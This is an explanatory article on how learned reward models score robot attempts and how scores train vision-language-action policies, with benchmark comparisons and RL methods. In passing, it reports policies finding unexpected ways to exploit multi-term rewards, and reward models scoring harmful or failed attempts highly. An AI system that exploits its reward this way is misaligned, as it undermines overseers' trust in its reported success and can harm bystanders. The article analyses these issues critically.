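# Learned reward models for robot policies: can they make real-world deployment safer?

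## What are learned reward models, and why train robots with them?

A learned reward model is a neural network that scores a robot's attempt at a task. It takes the instruction and a recording of the attempt, usually video, and outputs a number or series of numbers for how well the attempt carried out the instruction. Developers use these scores to train the robot further, so that it does more of what scored well. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods, all of which draw on foundation models, which are large networks that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Some robotics companies now present training against a score as the way to make robots dependable enough for factories, shops and homes.

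### A robot arm clears a table

Suppose a robot arm is told to put two cups and two plates from a table into a tub. The program that turns the robot's observations into movements is its *policy*. In many of the newest robots, the policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). A VLA extends a *vision-language model* (VLM), a network that takes images or video with text and outputs text or scores, so that it can also output robot actions. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes images from three cameras, the positions of the joints and grippers, and a written instruction, and it produces joint angles and gripper commands 50 times a second.

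VLAs usually start with *imitation learning*. A person clears the table many times by steering the arm remotely, and training then adjusts the network until its output matches the person's movements in the recorded situations. The resulting policy works, but not reliably. *ζ0* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, tested each policy ten times on a table-clearing task, and four of the policies succeeded 5, 7, 8 and 9 times. Ten attempts are too few to rank the four with much confidence, since one more failure lowers the success rate by ten points, but all four failed too often to be left unsupervised.

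*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. The policy makes an attempt, the recording of which roboticists call a *rollout*, something assigns rewards to the rollout, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that earns more. In the definition that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, use, the aim is the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

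where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. For VLAs this usually comes second, as *post-training*: further training of a policy that imitation has already brought to the point of clearing the table some of the time.

Training then depends on the source of the rewards, which can be a person, a hand-written rule, or a reward model. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a reward model as a function that takes a whole rollout and an instruction and gives a score for every moment of the rollout. In the table example, a model that gives a *progress score* might output 0.25 when the first cup lands in the tub and 1 when all four dishes are in.

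### What happened and what will happen

A reward model scores what has happened so far, while a *value function* predicts how well the rest of the attempt will go. They are easy to confuse because both put a number on the same frame of video. Say three of the four dishes are in the tub and the arm has just picked up the last plate by its wet edge. The progress score is 0.75 however the arm holds the plate. A good value function's prediction would already have dropped, because attempts with a grip like that tend to end with the plate on the floor. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's plain-language account of its work, compares this to chess, where the reward comes for winning the game and the value function predicts the chance of winning from the position on the board. As Liang and colleagues point out, expected reward, which the value function predicts, also changes when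 the policy changes, even if every dish is where it was.

Developers want a value function mainly because it helps them find the movement that made the difference. In the scheme of Amin and colleagues, every step costs 1 point, a successful end costs nothing further, and a failed end brings a large penalty. For an attempt that is going to succeed, the value of a moment is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. The *advantage* of a stretch of movement is the reward during that stretch, plus the value at its end, minus the value at its start. (In the general form that *RLinf-VLA* (2025) gives, A = Q − V: the expected total reward after taking a particular action, minus the expected total before choosing one.)

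In an invented example, the value function gives −300 just before the last grasp, and the grasp takes 50 steps. With a firm grip, the value afterwards is −200, so the advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = +50, which means the arm is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. With a slippery grip, the value afterwards is −400, so the advantage is −150, which marks the grasp as the mistake before the plate falls.

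The distinction matters for reading the evidence because some of the most impressive results use a learned value function but not a learned reward model. In the work of Amin and colleagues, people label each rollout as a success or a failure, the rewards follow from the label, and only the value function is learned. *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robot maker Humanoid's account of training by practice on real hardware, describes a plain success signal plus penalties for errors that are easy to detect. Evidence that practice against a score improves robots is not necessarily evidence that a trained model can supply the score. Amin and colleagues also retrain their value function on each new batch of outcomes, so its bad predictions are eventually checked against actual results. A reward model has no such check built in, because the training treats its scores as the results.

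### The case for practice

Proponents of learned reward models start from the problem that a robot's small errors lead to bigger ones. If the arm puts its gripper a centimetre too far left and nudges a cup, the cup ends up in a slightly different position from any in the demonstrations, and the policy is more likely to make another, bigger mistake there. Physical Intelligence says this compounding is why it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Training the policy to copy the robot's own recorded attempts would not help, because it would learn to repeat its mistakes, so training needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

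Humanoid raises two further objections to imitation. First, the policy copies the demonstrator's speed and quality. Playing the movements faster doesn't work well because the gripper has a maximum closing speed, so the arm begins to pull back before the fingers have shut. Second, demonstrations show only good behaviour, so a policy that learns from them learns almost nothing about what to avoid.

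A middle way is for a person to watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong, so that the training data include recoveries from the robot's actual mistakes. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a paper on another VLA, objects that this still needs continuous human supervision. Amin and colleagues found that taking over disrupts the attempt, that even experts cannot guarantee corrections of consistent quality, and that corrections do little to improve subtler things such as overall speed. They use corrections only to fix large mistakes and have the robot improve the rest through practice.

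The argument about speed seems right, but the idea that the demonstrator limits how well a policy can do explains less about reliability than its prominence suggests. Liang and colleagues note that the large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Policies that learn from demonstrations still fail often, so the demonstrator's success rate can hardly be what limits them. Compounding errors and the lack of failures in the data are better explanations.

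Learning from human behaviour also still has room to improve. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company Figure reports that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained the same way but without pretraining on the company's dataset of human behaviour. That is a big gain from better data, though the company reported the results itself and the robots still failed to complete nearly half of the trials. The case for practice is probably strongest for turning a policy that mostly works into one that almost always does.

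### Why a trained model should supply the score

Human scoring is slow. Humanoid's trained robot takes 12.8 seconds on average to lift a tote (a plastic crate) off a table. A person watching 2,000 of those attempts at normal speed would need just over seven hours.

A hand-written rule can score attempts without a person judging each one, but somebody has to write it. Liang and colleagues give an example that combines the distance to the target with a condition for success, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. An equivalent rule for the tub would measure how far each dish is from the tub and check that the gripper has let go. A simulator provides the position of every dish, but a real robot with three cameras would need extra equipment or software to measure it. The rule would also give full marks for putting a broken plate in the tub. More terms could be added to fix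 this, but Humanoid warns that when many terms interact, the policy often finds unexpected ways to exploit them. Each new task also needs its own rule. Lee and colleagues describe the existing options as "labor-intensive human labeling or brittle, handcrafted objectives".

If it worked, a reward model trained on scored rollouts from many tasks would solve both problems, because it could score any task that someone can describe in words and film. Some tasks need this more than others. When Humanoid trained a robot to move steel rings from a bin to a conveyor, the robot practised only the picking stage, which was the hard part but could be rewarded using a simple automatic check. Folding a napkin is harder to score. Tian and colleagues mention a robot that tears part of the napkin as it folds, and it is hard to imagine a rule that would catch this. Clearing a table falls somewhere in between,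 because it is easy to count the dishes in a tub but hard to notice a chipped plate.

### Forty failures a day, or two

All this effort goes into the last few percent because robots repeat their tasks so many times. Humanoid, which is aiming for 99.9% success, says that a robot at a work station repeats its task thousands of times a day. The tote-lifting robot would make 2,000 attempts in a little over seven hours at its reported rate of 279 totes an hour. The expected number of failures in that time is 2,000 times the failure rate.

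| Success rate | Failures in 2,000 attempts | Average gap between failures at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | about 2 minutes |
| 98% | 40 | about 11 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 | about 3.5 hours |

The company reports that its robot has reached 98% success on another task, picking bottles from a cluttered tote and handing them to a person. If someone has to deal with each failure in person, a 98% success rate still keeps an attendant busy all day, whereas at 99.9% one attendant could look after a whole row of robots. Even at 99.9%, a robot making 2,000 attempts a day would get through only about one day in seven without a failure, assuming failures are independent (0.999^2,000 ≈ 13.5%).

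### Finishing the task and doing no harm

*Reliability* is how often a robot completes its task. *Safety* is how rarely it harms people, property or itself, whether or not it completes the task. The interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* groups the two together, answering "Reliability and safety" when asked about the biggest remaining bottleneck.

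The arm might reach for a cup, close its gripper on air, miss again and run out of time. That attempt is one of the forty failures, though it leaves the table unchanged. The arm might instead put all four dishes in the tub but, while carrying the last plate, knock over a bowl of soup that a guest is still eating. That attempt counts as a success because the dishes are in the tub. Tian and colleagues show a similar real case. The instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl, but the lid hit the bowl while the reward models' scores kept rising.

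A robot's success rate doesn't limit how often it causes harm while completing its task. Suppose a robot succeeds in 99.9% of attempts but knocks something over in one of every hundred successes. In 2,000 attempts, it would fail twice and knock something over about twenty times while succeeding, and the success rate its maker advertises would include those twenty attempts as ordinary successes.

Reliability and safety do overlap, since a robot that drops fewer plates both fails less and breaks less. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the Physical Intelligence paper, shows the value function marking it as a mistake when a robot tips over a water filter it was supposed to take out of a refrigerator. Humanoid ends an attempt whenever the force at the robot's wrist passes a threshold, and reports that the robot triggered this stop less and less often over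 a training run. But the filter was the object of the task, and passing the force limit ended the robot's chance of a reward. The guest's soup was not the object of the task and had no effect on the reward. Pressure for speed can even reduce safety, since an arm that moves 1.5 times as fast carries 2.25 times the kinetic energy into whatever it hits. When BMW had Figure's robots position sheet metal at its plant in South Carolina, the installation included additional safety barriers and partitions, regardless of the robots' success rate.

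Training a robot against a reward score increases whatever the score measures. A higher score could therefore mean that the robot finishes its task more often, or that it does less harm.

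## How is a reward model for robots built?

A reward model learns what to score from its training examples, and for robots those examples mostly show success. Open X-Embodiment, a shared dataset of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists of demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. A reward model trained only on this dataset could score almost every example correctly by giving everything the top score.

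Developers make most of their failure examples from videos of successes. Recording real failures would help, but someone would have to score each one, which is hard because progress can go up and then down again.

### One pepper, several scores

Lee and colleagues built RoboReward to give each whole attempt a single score from 1 to 5. They chose this scale after using three simulated tasks to compare reward models that output success or failure, progress as any number from 0 to 1, or progress in five steps. Policies trained on either kind of progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true reward, while policies trained on learned success-or-failure scores did clearly worse. Lee and colleagues chose five steps over a continuous scale because people can apply five steps more consistently.

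| Score | What the end of the video shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that is relevant to the instruction |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | The right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

One example is a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot on a stove. The video gets a 5 with its original instruction. The first way to turn it into a failure is *counterfactual relabelling*, which keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, describes the scene, the robot's movements and the final state from one frame per second of the video. It then plans new instructions for which the same video would count as a failure to different degrees, with scores in strict order from 1 to 4, and a smaller language model writes them.

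The instruction "Clean the pot on the stove" counts as no success because the robot cleaned nothing. "Place pepper in the shelf" counts as partial progress because the robot moved the pepper. A hypothetical instruction, "place the pepper in the pot with its stem pointing up", might get a 4 because small orientation errors count as minor under the prompts.

The second way is clipping, which keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at set fractions of its length. The pepper video might get a 2 if it stopped as the gripper closed, and a 3 if it stopped with the pepper above the pot.

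GPT-5 mini then checks every manufactured example against the rubric and rejects it if the score doesn't fit, the instruction names the wrong object, or the video doesn't show enough to judge. This pipeline is too slow to run while a robot practises, so Lee and colleagues use it to train a smaller model that can score an attempt in one go.

The dataset also includes RoboArena, a collection of real policy trials in which human evaluators scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The full training set has 45,072 pairs, each consisting of an attempt with its instruction and a score. It shares no task descriptions with the test set. RoboReward 4B and 8B are two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, trained on these pairs to predict the score. They have 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

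In the manufactured failures, the robot in the pepper video moves competently from start to finish, and it fails only because someone changed the instruction or cut the video short. Examples of physical mistakes, such as fumbling the pepper or knocking over the pot, can only come from RoboArena, which supplies 7,337 of the training pairs, or about 16%, all from one type of robot arm.

### How far off are the scores?

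To test the result, Lee and colleagues made RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot, and ran 22 VLMs on it. A person checked the label of every attempt. The error measure is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

where N is the number of attempts, r̂ᵢ is the model's score for attempt i and rᵢ is the correct score. Giving a 4 to an attempt that deserves a 5 is an error of 1. For comparison, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

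| Rank | Model | Average error | Error on RoboArena | Range across the 23 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.100 to 1.394 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.158 to 1.592 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.211 to 1.366 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.330 to 1.933 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 0.283 to 1.789 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.420 to 1.423 |
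| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.300 to 2.070 |

The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025, so the ranking does not show what later general-purpose models can do. It does show that a small model with the right training can match much larger ones, and that training on robot data is not enough by itself. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 specifically to estimate progress on robot tasks, but it ranked eleventh.

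GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because it helped to write and check the manufactured labels, and the human annotators saw its reasoning before they accepted or rejected each one. On RoboArena, where human evaluators supplied the scores, GPT-5 mini does slightly worse than the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B. RoboReward's lead is also smaller there. Reward training cut the 8B model's error by 0.227 on average, but by only 0.079 on RoboArena.

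The variation between robots matters more than the ranking. RoboReward 8B's error is 0.1 points on one arm's pick-and-place tasks and 1.4 points on a pair of arms handling a towel. All 22 models had an error of at least 1.0 on the towel. On a third dataset, which includes setting a table and making coffee, RoboReward 8B's error was 1.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.167. RoboReward had fewer than 170 training examples for each of its two worst datasets, but a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the errors, because it had only 97 for another dataset on which its error was below 0.5. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would score a particular factory's robot.

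The mean absolute error also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. In one attempt to open a drawer, the gripper ended up beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the video, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box backwards, apparently filling in what usually happens next. This is a *false positive*, a failed or harmful attempt that gets a good score. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer. The direction matters because a false positive teaches the policy to repeat a failure, while an overly harsh score mostly weakens what the policy learns from a success.

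Even so, more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies in the three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83.

Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without any manufactured failures. Its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, far worse than the 1.032 of the same Qwen3-VL with no reward training. Leaving out only the clipped videos gave an error of 1.075, so relabelling without clipping was no better than no reward training. But on RoboArena the three trained versions scored almost the same, at 0.806 with all the training data, 0.797 without manufactured failures and 0.813 without clipping.

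Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's real failures are too narrow because they come from one platform, and that manufactured failures supply the missing breadth. This is plausible, but the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena come from the same pipeline as the manufactured failures used in training. The experiment therefore shows that training on manufactured failures helps a model score manufactured failures, but not whether it helps with real failures on a robot that the model has never seen fail.

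### Which of these two attempts is better?

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) handles the difficulty of scoring failures differently. Its model, Robometer, learns progress from successful attempts and learns from failed ones mainly by comparing them with other attempts. Suppose an arm puts three dishes in the tub and then tips the tub over. It is hard to say whether its progress was 0.2 or 0.6, but easy to say that it did worse than an arm that cleared the table.

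Robometer starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. During training it takes an instruction and two videos, both cut down to eight frames so that their length gives nothing away. For each frame of the first video it outputs a progress value and a probability that the task is complete, and at the end it outputs a probability that the first video is the better one. Training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong. Here the loss has three parts with equal weight:

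L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The preference loss is L_pref = −log q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the better video. The loss is about 0.11 if q is 0.9 and about 2.3 if q is 0.1, so the model is penalized heavily for confident mistakes.

The progress loss applies to each frame of the first video:

L_prog = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ wₜᵢ log p̂ₜᵢ

T is the number of frames. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, and p̂ₜᵢ is the probability it gives to bin i at frame t. The target for a complete successful video is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The weights wₜᵢ split each target between the two bins with the nearest centres. Since 0.5 is midway between the centres of the fifth and sixth bins, each gets a weight of one half. Robometer then averages the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities, to get a single progress score.

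The success loss, L_succ, applies the same kind of penalty to the model's yes-or-no prediction of whether the task is complete at a given frame. Most frames come before completion, so the developers give the rarer "yes" answers extra weight.

These targets make sense only if each video ends when the task does. Human operators often stop recording late, so Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues watched ten videos from each data source, marked when the task was finished, and treated everything after the typical finishing point as complete.

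They form the pairs of videos in three ways:

- **Different quality.** A success goes up against a failed or weaker attempt at the same instruction.
- **Different tasks.** If the instruction is to put a plate in the tub, a video of an arm wiping the table loses, and its progress target is 0 throughout.
- **Video rewinding.** Part of a success plays forwards and then backwards, so that a cup that has just gone into the tub seems to come out again. The progress targets fall as it does so, and the rewound version loses to the original.

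When the first video is an unscored failure, the developers switch off the progress loss because nobody knows the correct progress values. The failure then affects training only through the comparison.

The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 trajectories (recorded attempts) from 21 kinds of robot and some videos of people in kitchens. It has fewer separate recordings than that, because some are counted once per camera and one source counts each subtask separately, which turns 34,098 long recordings into 216,911 trajectories. Failures on real robots are scarce. The datasets that mix failures with successes add up to about 140,000 trajectories, or 13% of the total, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated. About 38,000 trajectories in these datasets, under 4% of the total, were recorded on real robots.

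### A stopwatch would pass the first test

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on attempts recorded at three universities, in scenes that none of the models had trained on. (The paper gives the number of attempts as 976 in the text and 571 in the table.) The first of their two main measures is the correlation between predicted progress and time in videos of successful attempts. Robometer scores 0.94 out of 1, and RoboReward 0.88. However, a timer that ignored the robot would score a perfect 1, because its reading rises steadily.

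The second measure, Kendall's τ, measures whether the model's final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task correctly. It is the number of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0. Robometer scores 0.64, so it orders about 82% of pairs correctly if there are no ties. RoboReward 4B scores 0.50 and RoboReward 8B scores 0.47. RoboReward may be at a disadvantage because it can give only five different scores and ties add nothing to τ, but the result suggests that it can recognise some real failures in unfamiliar scenes.

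The ablation shows why the second measure is the one to watch:

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Average gap between final scores of successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress, preferences and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, while the ranking score doubles. A model can follow successful videos almost perfectly and still barely distinguish them from failures. Preferences help even without recorded failures, because wrong-task pairs and rewound videos serve as substitutes. The final gap is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small enough for the scores of many successes and failures to overlap.

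Robometer shows the same pattern when it compares two videos directly. It picks the video that matches the instruction 97.6% of the time when the videos show different tasks, but picks the better attempt only 82.5% of the time when they differ in quality. A robot that practises a single task needs a reward model that can judge quality, which is the harder problem.

Each team's model does better on the benchmark that team designed, but the gap between the two designs is narrower on RoboRewardBench. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an average error of 0.75 there, between those of RoboReward 4B and 8B. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues think larger models do better on this benchmark because it uses five-point labels and scores only the end of each attempt.

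Further training on data like the user's own may help more than the choice between them. On a separate collection of 11,000 robot successes and failures, Robometer's τ rose from 0.436 as released to 0.802 after further training on that collection. An ordinary Qwen3-VL given the same extra training reached only 0.102.

### Four other designs

The cheapest option is to prompt a general-purpose VLM without further training. A method called GVL gives the model a video's frames in shuffled order, has it estimate the progress in each, and then puts the estimates back in sequence. Shuffling stops the model from simply raising its estimate from one frame to the next. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues ran GVL with GPT-5 mini, it ranked attempts poorly. The same model came second on RoboRewardBench, where it saw the frames in order and had to give only one score, so how developers set the task seems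 to matter a great deal.

ReWiND, an earlier model, used rewound videos as *synthetic negatives*, or artificial examples of failure. Lee and colleagues object that rewinding ignores what the demonstration is about, but when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues removed one kind of pair at a time from Robometer's training, dropping the rewound videos lowered τ the most, from 0.64 to 0.48. ReWiND's own network is much smaller than a VLM, and its ranking was no better than chance even after training on RBM-1M. It was meant for small datasets, so this result is mainly evidence that a model needs a VLM's broad earlier training to handle unfamiliar robots.

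Robo-Dopamine gives *process rewards*, which score the steps towards a goal as well as the outcome. It compares two moments of an attempt, estimates how much progress the robot has made or lost between them, and adds these estimates into a running score. It normally also receives a picture of the finished task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues left the picture out to compare all the models fairly, so their test probably understates how well Robo-Dopamine performs.

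| Model | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ReWiND, trained on RBM-1M | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B, no goal picture | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, trained on RBM-1M | 0.94 | 0.64 |

All these figures come from Robometer's developers, who also collected the test videos.

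*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses three separate models, each starting from Qwen3-VL 8B. A contrastive model compares an earlier frame with a later one and outputs +1 if the later frame is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away. A progress model scores a single frame from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its training labels are based on elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a demonstration is labelled 0.5. A completion model outputs 1 if the task is done and 0 if not.

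The gains over the untuned Qwen3-VL were modest. The contrastive model's τ rose from 0.257 to 0.296. The progress model's average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302, and the share of its answers within 0.2 of the label rose from 42% to 51%. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames are, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.273, lower than the trained model's. The labels may be part of the problem, since a robot that pauses for half the video is still credited with half the progress. Wu and colleagues nevertheless report that policies improved when they trained on these progress scores, so noisy scores can still be useful.

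### One score at the end, or one per frame

RoboReward's single score measures how an attempt turned out but doesn't identify which movement was responsible. A policy that issues 50 commands a second issues 1,500 in a 30-second attempt, and all of them share one score. If the arm clears three dishes and drops the fourth, training requires many more attempts, or a good value function, to identify the last grasp as the problem.

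A per-frame score can show when a task went wrong. In one example from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's progress score rises during the approach and falls sharply at the drop. RoboReward's score stays high, though its developers never meant it to score single frames. A per-frame model can also detect when the task is complete, so that the robot stops before undoing its work.

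The finer, per-frame score is harder to get right. A person can check one label per video, as Lee and colleagues had people do for their benchmark, but checking every frame would take far longer. Developers instead assume that progress rises steadily with time, which is wrong whenever one part of a task is slower than another. If an arm spends the first half of a demonstration lining up its grip, its progress is labeled 0.5 before it has moved a dish.

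Per-frame scores also depend on how the instruction is worded. On a coffee-making task with several stages, Robometer's progress score stalled or sometimes fell when the instruction was brief, but rose steadily when it listed the steps, such as picking up the pod, closing the lid and placing the cup. Developers can leave the steps out if they only score the finished coffee, but to get useful scores along the way they have to write them out or have another model do it.

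## How do reward scores change what the robot does?

A reward score changes what a robot does only when developers use it to train the policy or to choose between actions the policy proposes. The main methods differ in what they update, what data they need and how far the robot's behaviour can move from that of the original policy. This last difference matters for safety because the further the behaviour moves, the less informative tests of the original policy are about the new one.

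| Method | What it updates | Data it needs | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (PPO) | The whole policy | Fresh rollouts from the current policy | A limit on each update, but not on the total |
| Advantage conditioning (RECAP) | The whole policy | Demonstrations, corrections and all past rollouts | Mostly the behaviour in the data |
| Reward-weighted imitation (RA-BC) | The whole policy | Existing demonstrations | Mostly the behaviour in the demonstrations |
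| Noise steering (DSRL) | A small added network | About 40 to 150 new rollouts per real-robot task | The actions that the frozen policy can produce |
| Residual policy (PLD) | A small added network, then the whole policy | Many new rollouts, then recordings of successes | A limit on the size of each correction |
| Best of N | Nothing | Whatever trained the scorer | The candidates that the policy proposes |

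The training works the same way whether the scores come from people, an automatic check or a learned reward model. Most of the experiments below used scores from people or automatic checks.

### Policy gradients and the clipped update

In *policy-gradient* training, the robot attempts the task, a value function helps to turn the rewards into an advantage for each action, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The most common version, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), limits each update. It compares how probable an action is under the new policy and under the policy that collected the data:

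ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

Here a is the action and o is what the robot observed. Training then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps ρ within ε of 1. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the arm clearing the table picks up plates by the rim 40% of the time. If that grip has a positive advantage, the update gains nothing from raising its share above 48%. If the advantage is negative, the update gains nothing from lowering the share below 32%.

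The limit applies to one round of data. The robot then collects new rollouts, and the limit applies again relative to the updated policy. If every round reached the limit, a movement that the policy makes 1% of the time could reach about 6% after ten rounds and 38% after twenty. PPO therefore changes a policy gradually but doesn't limit the total change over many rounds.

PPO also needs to know the probability of each action, which is awkward for robots that use *flow matching*. A flow-matching policy starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into an *action chunk*, a short stretch of movement:

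x ← x + v(x, o)δ

The network outputs the direction v, and δ is the step size. The network does not output a probability for the finished movement. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the probability ratio that PPO needs as analytically intractable for these policies. According to *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), direct estimates of the probability are inaccurate when the policy uses only a few refinement steps. The steps are also deterministic once the starting numbers are set, so they add no variation for PPO to learn from.

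The usual fix is to add random noise during the refinement. Each noisy step then follows a normal distribution with a known centre and width, so its probability is easy to calculate. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) multiplies these step probabilities to get the probability of the whole path from noise to movement.

If the noise put a single joint angle one standard deviation above the old policy's centre, and training moves the centre up by a fifth of a standard deviation, then ρ = exp((1² − 0.8²)/2) ≈ 1.20, which already reaches the limit. A chunk from π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, contains 1,600 such numbers. Their ratios multiply, so together they can reach the limit even when each number shifts much less.

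Chen, Liu and colleagues describe two ways to add the noise. Flow-Noise trains an extra network to set the amount of noise and discards it afterwards. Flow-SDE sets the amount by a formula and corrects the refinement so that the overall distribution of movements stays the same. To save computation, Flow-SDE adds noise at only one randomly chosen step. Humanoid uses a method similar to Flow-SDE on its real robots and never adds noise at the last step, which makes the arms less jittery.

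Humanoid's policy runs on a chip inside the robot but trains on different chips in a data centre, and the same network gives slightly different probabilities on each. This difference distorts ρ and can make training diverge. The company now recalculates the probabilities on the training computer instead of using those from the robot.

Another of Humanoid's problems shows that a policy can change in ways the reward doesn't cover. While the robot carries out one chunk, the VLA prepares the next. It receives the movements that the robot will make in the meantime and should copy them into the start of its output so that the two chunks join smoothly. The reward applied only to movements that the robot carried out, so nothing kept the copying accurate. Errors carried over from chunk to chunk, joints outside the task, such as those of the idle arm, slowly drifted, and training eventually broke down.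 Humanoid fixed this with an extra loss term for the copied section. A drifting idle arm could hit someone beside the robot, but a score for picking up bottles might not change.

### RECAP: labelling actions as good or bad

PPO makes poor use of old recordings because it depends on a comparison with the policy that made them. Physical Intelligence designed RECAP, the method behind π*0.6, to learn from demonstrations, human corrections and the rollouts of every earlier version. Each cycle has three steps:

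1. Robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts a person also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function trains on all the attempts so far.
3. The value function gives every action an advantage, the advantage becomes a good-or-bad label, and the policy trains with that label as an extra input.

RECAP uses the step costs and failure penalty described earlier. Physical Intelligence divides the values by the length of the task's longest attempts, so they run from −1 to 0. Like Robometer's progress score, the value is a probability-weighted average over bins. RECAP uses 201 bins to cover this range. The training target is the bin that contains the attempt's actual result. If a task's longest attempts take 1,000 steps, an even chance of finishing in 300 steps (−0.3) or failing (−1) would have a value of −0.65.

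If a reward model supplied the labels and scored a failure as a success, every moment of that attempt would get the wrong target. In a 600-step attempt, for example, the first moment would get a target of −0.6 instead of one near −1.

For the advantage, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead:

A_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_{t+49} + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t)

On the 1,000-step scale, 50 steps add −0.05 to the reward. If the value rises from −0.40 to −0.30 while the arm grasps a plate, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.05. If the value falls to −0.45 instead, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.45 + 0.40 = −0.10.

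An action is labeled good if its advantage is above a threshold, which the developers usually set so that about 40% of the rollout data qualify. "Good" therefore means better than most of what the robot has been doing, so even a poor batch contains many actions labeled good. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, the developers set the threshold so that only about 10% qualified. They always label human corrections as good because they assume the experts correct well.

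The label enters the policy as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Training is then ordinary imitation of good and bad actions alike, with no need for PPO's ratio. When the robot works, its input always contains the positive label. In theory, this gives the policy

π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) × (π_ref(a | good, o) / π_ref(a | o))^w

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the *reference policy* π_ref is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. If w is 1, the right-hand side is simply the share of each action among the good ones.

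Suppose half of the recorded grasps take a plate by its dry edge and half by its wet edge, and 60% of the dry grasps but only 20% of the wet ones count as good. Three-quarters of the good grasps are then dry, so the new policy grips the dry edge 75% of the time instead of 50%. With w = 2, it would do so 90% of the time. Physical Intelligence leaves the label out of 30% of the training examples so that it can raise w without retraining the policy. But it found that high values of w push movements towards the limits of what the policy has learned and can make them too aggressive, so it relies mainly on the threshold.

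The formula cannot raise the probability of a grip that nobody has tried. To move further beyond the behavior in its data, the policy needs more training cycles, with each version's attempts becoming data for the next. Physical Intelligence retrains the policy and the value function from the original pre-trained networks in every cycle because it found that this helps avoid drift.

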